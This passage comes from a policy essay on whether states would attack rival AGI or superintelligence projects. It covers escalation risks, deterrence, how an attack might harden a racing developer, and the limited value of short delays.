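Burdette and Demelash also find that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This seems plausible, because a government that already had AGI would know what the technology could do and might use it to plan the attack, while a government trying to stop a rival from getting there first would be risking war over a forecast. If they are right, coming second would also be more frightening, since the loser might expect the winner to destroy its AI projects. But the United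 States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't attack the Soviet Union to keep it. In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme and decided against it.

Other writers think a state facing permanent subordination would accept great risks. Delaney argues that most countries put their sovereignty above everything else, so China would go to extraordinary lengths to protect its own. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis as a precedent. President Kennedy thought the chance of war was between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. Kennedy accepted that risk over missiles that threatened his country much less than an all-powerful rival would. But he chose a naval blockade instead of an air strike, partly because it gave the Soviet Union a chance to back down.

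Wildeford and Delaney reply that a government will risk war only if it knows that a rival is about to dominate it, and it may not be confident of this. Suppose a government thinks subordination would be half as bad as nuclear war. If it is 90 percent sure that a rival will subordinate it without an attack, and thinks an attack has a 60 percent chance of preventing this, it should attack if it expects doing so to raise the risk of nuclear war by less than 27 percentage points. If it is only 30 percent sure, and gives the attack a 20 percent chance, the limit drops to 3 points.

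The two sides of this argument therefore disagree mainly about what leaders will believe. For now, doubts about both ASI and sabotage favour Burdette and Demelash's view that war is unlikely. The doubts about ASI would disappear quickly if governments saw an intelligence explosion under way. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that an adversary might hold back if it became more confident, even without being certain, that the United States wouldn't subordinate it. In the example, if the government's estimate of the chance of subordination fell from 90 to 45 percent, the risk of nuclear war it would accept would also halve.

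A war that began for other reasons could also make states somewhat less reluctant to attack AI infrastructure. Delaney notes that attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan. Ukraine's attacks on data centres in nuclear-armed Russia in 2026 support this. They did not provoke a nuclear response, but the two countries had already been at war for more than four years. A missile strike on an American or Chinese data centre in peacetime would start a war.

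### How a limited attack could spread

An attacker might intend only to stop a training run, but the target would have to guess its intention. Data centres that train AI may also serve banks, hospitals and the armed forces. Delaney warns that an attack on AI infrastructure could look more escalatory than the attacker meant, because that infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power. If a strike also interrupted military communications, commanders might think an invasion or nuclear attack was about to follow.

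Cyberattacks carry a different danger, though they seem safer because they needn't kill anyone. Rendall and colleagues point out that a secret cyberattack could lead a government into a confrontation unaware that its systems were already compromised. It might take a firm line because it overestimated its strength. The attacker couldn't correct this mistake without revealing the attack, which might end its access.

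Advanced AI could make the use of force more dangerous by weakening confidence in nuclear deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* argues that as it becomes easier to destroy nuclear weapons before their owner can use them, every nuclear power has to take ambiguous signs of attack more seriously and keep its forces on higher alert. A government in that position might mistake a conventional strike on its data centres for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. Even if Fearon is right that ASI couldn't disarm a nuclear power, a frightened government might launch its weapons because it wrongly believed it was about to lose them.

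The United States could try to protect its lead by deliberately making escalation more likely. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which it would commit itself to massive retaliation against sabotage, harden its AI projects and conceal their progress. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed redlines. The strategy would suit a government that believes it can win the race, since it keeps outright victory possible. China would then have to choose between accepting American dominance and testing whether the threat was real.

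### A racer who takes an attack as proof

A successful attack should discourage a developer because it shows that the rival is willing to attack. In the earlier example, a government saw only an even chance that its rival would dare to attack, so it put m, the chance of being stopped, at 32 percent, below the 50 percent needed to deter it. After an attack, that doubt is gone, so m rises to 64 percent and the government should give up.

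But the attack may also convince the government that it will never be safe until it wins. If restraint then seems worth 0 instead of 0.2, m has to reach 75 percent to deter the government, and it races on. If the government also hides the project well enough to halve the rival's chance of noticing it, m falls back to 32 percent. The rival has also lost the element of surprise.

An attack could strengthen the racer's belief that ASI is worth having. Suppose the racer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that ASI would be decisive, and that its rival would attack 40 percent of the time if the rival had good evidence of this and 10 percent of the time otherwise. An attack should then raise the racer's estimate to 80 percent. Officials who had argued for caution would find it harder to say that the race was imaginary.

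The earlier cases give this worry some support, since Iraq and Iran both became harder to monitor after they were attacked. Iraq's programme became secret and turned towards weapons after Osirak, and Iran restricted inspectors after the strikes of 2025. However, neither government was racing in the belief that it could win, as some ASI developers might be, and both had other reasons for secrecy.

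An AI developer would have a harder time hiding its work, because today's largest training runs use so much electricity. To stay hidden, it might have to run a smaller project and progress more slowly. That project could still be more dangerous, since fewer outsiders would see its mistakes and its managers would fear another attack if they took too long. *Demonstrating Restraint* raises the related concern that foreign governments might develop AI more and more recklessly to keep pace with the United States.

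A developer that had thought its rival was bluffing might stop after a single attack, but the attack would confirm the fears of a developer worried about subordination. The attacker might not know which kind of developer it faced until after it attacked.

### When a short delay is worth having

Someone who accepts these doubts can still argue that a delay of a few months is valuable when so much is at stake. Suppose a project has a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe if it finishes on time, and another year of safety research would reduce that to 18 percent. Suppose also that an attack would gain that year but have a 2 percent chance of causing a nuclear war half as bad as the catastrophe. The war risk would cancel half of the benefit, and the attack would still be worthwhile. But if the developer resumed in secret and skipped enough precautions to bring the risk of catastrophe back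 to 20 percent, the attack would have made things worse.

A delay also helps only if no other developer, including the attacker, finishes an equally dangerous system in the meantime. If a second, equally dangerous developer is three months behind the first, destroying the first project gains three months at most, however long that project takes to rebuild. To gain more time, the attacker would have to stop both, and perhaps a third. If China halted an American project and then used the time to finish its own, the world would be no safer unless China's was less dangerous.

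Delaney thinks the value of a delay depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to solve the alignment problem with more time, and how good a future shared by the United States and China would be. He adds that if alignment is nearly impossible without a major pause, slowing the United States down could justify some strikes and some risk of escalation. But a short delay by itself also achieves the least in that case. If researchers need five years, an attack that gains six months provides only a tenth of that time. Gaining all five years would take ten such attacks, each of which would risk war, and the target would become better protected along the way.

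If an attack only briefly delayed a rival's ASI project, the delay would be useful mainly as time to negotiate. After Stuxnet, diplomats eventually reached the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, though sanctions and a change of government in Iran probably mattered more than the worm. The 2025 strikes led to another war. An attacker that wanted an agreement would need terms ready before it struck, including a halt to its own ASI project that the other side could verify. Without such terms, a developer that already feared losing would have little reason to do anything during the delay except prepare to race again.
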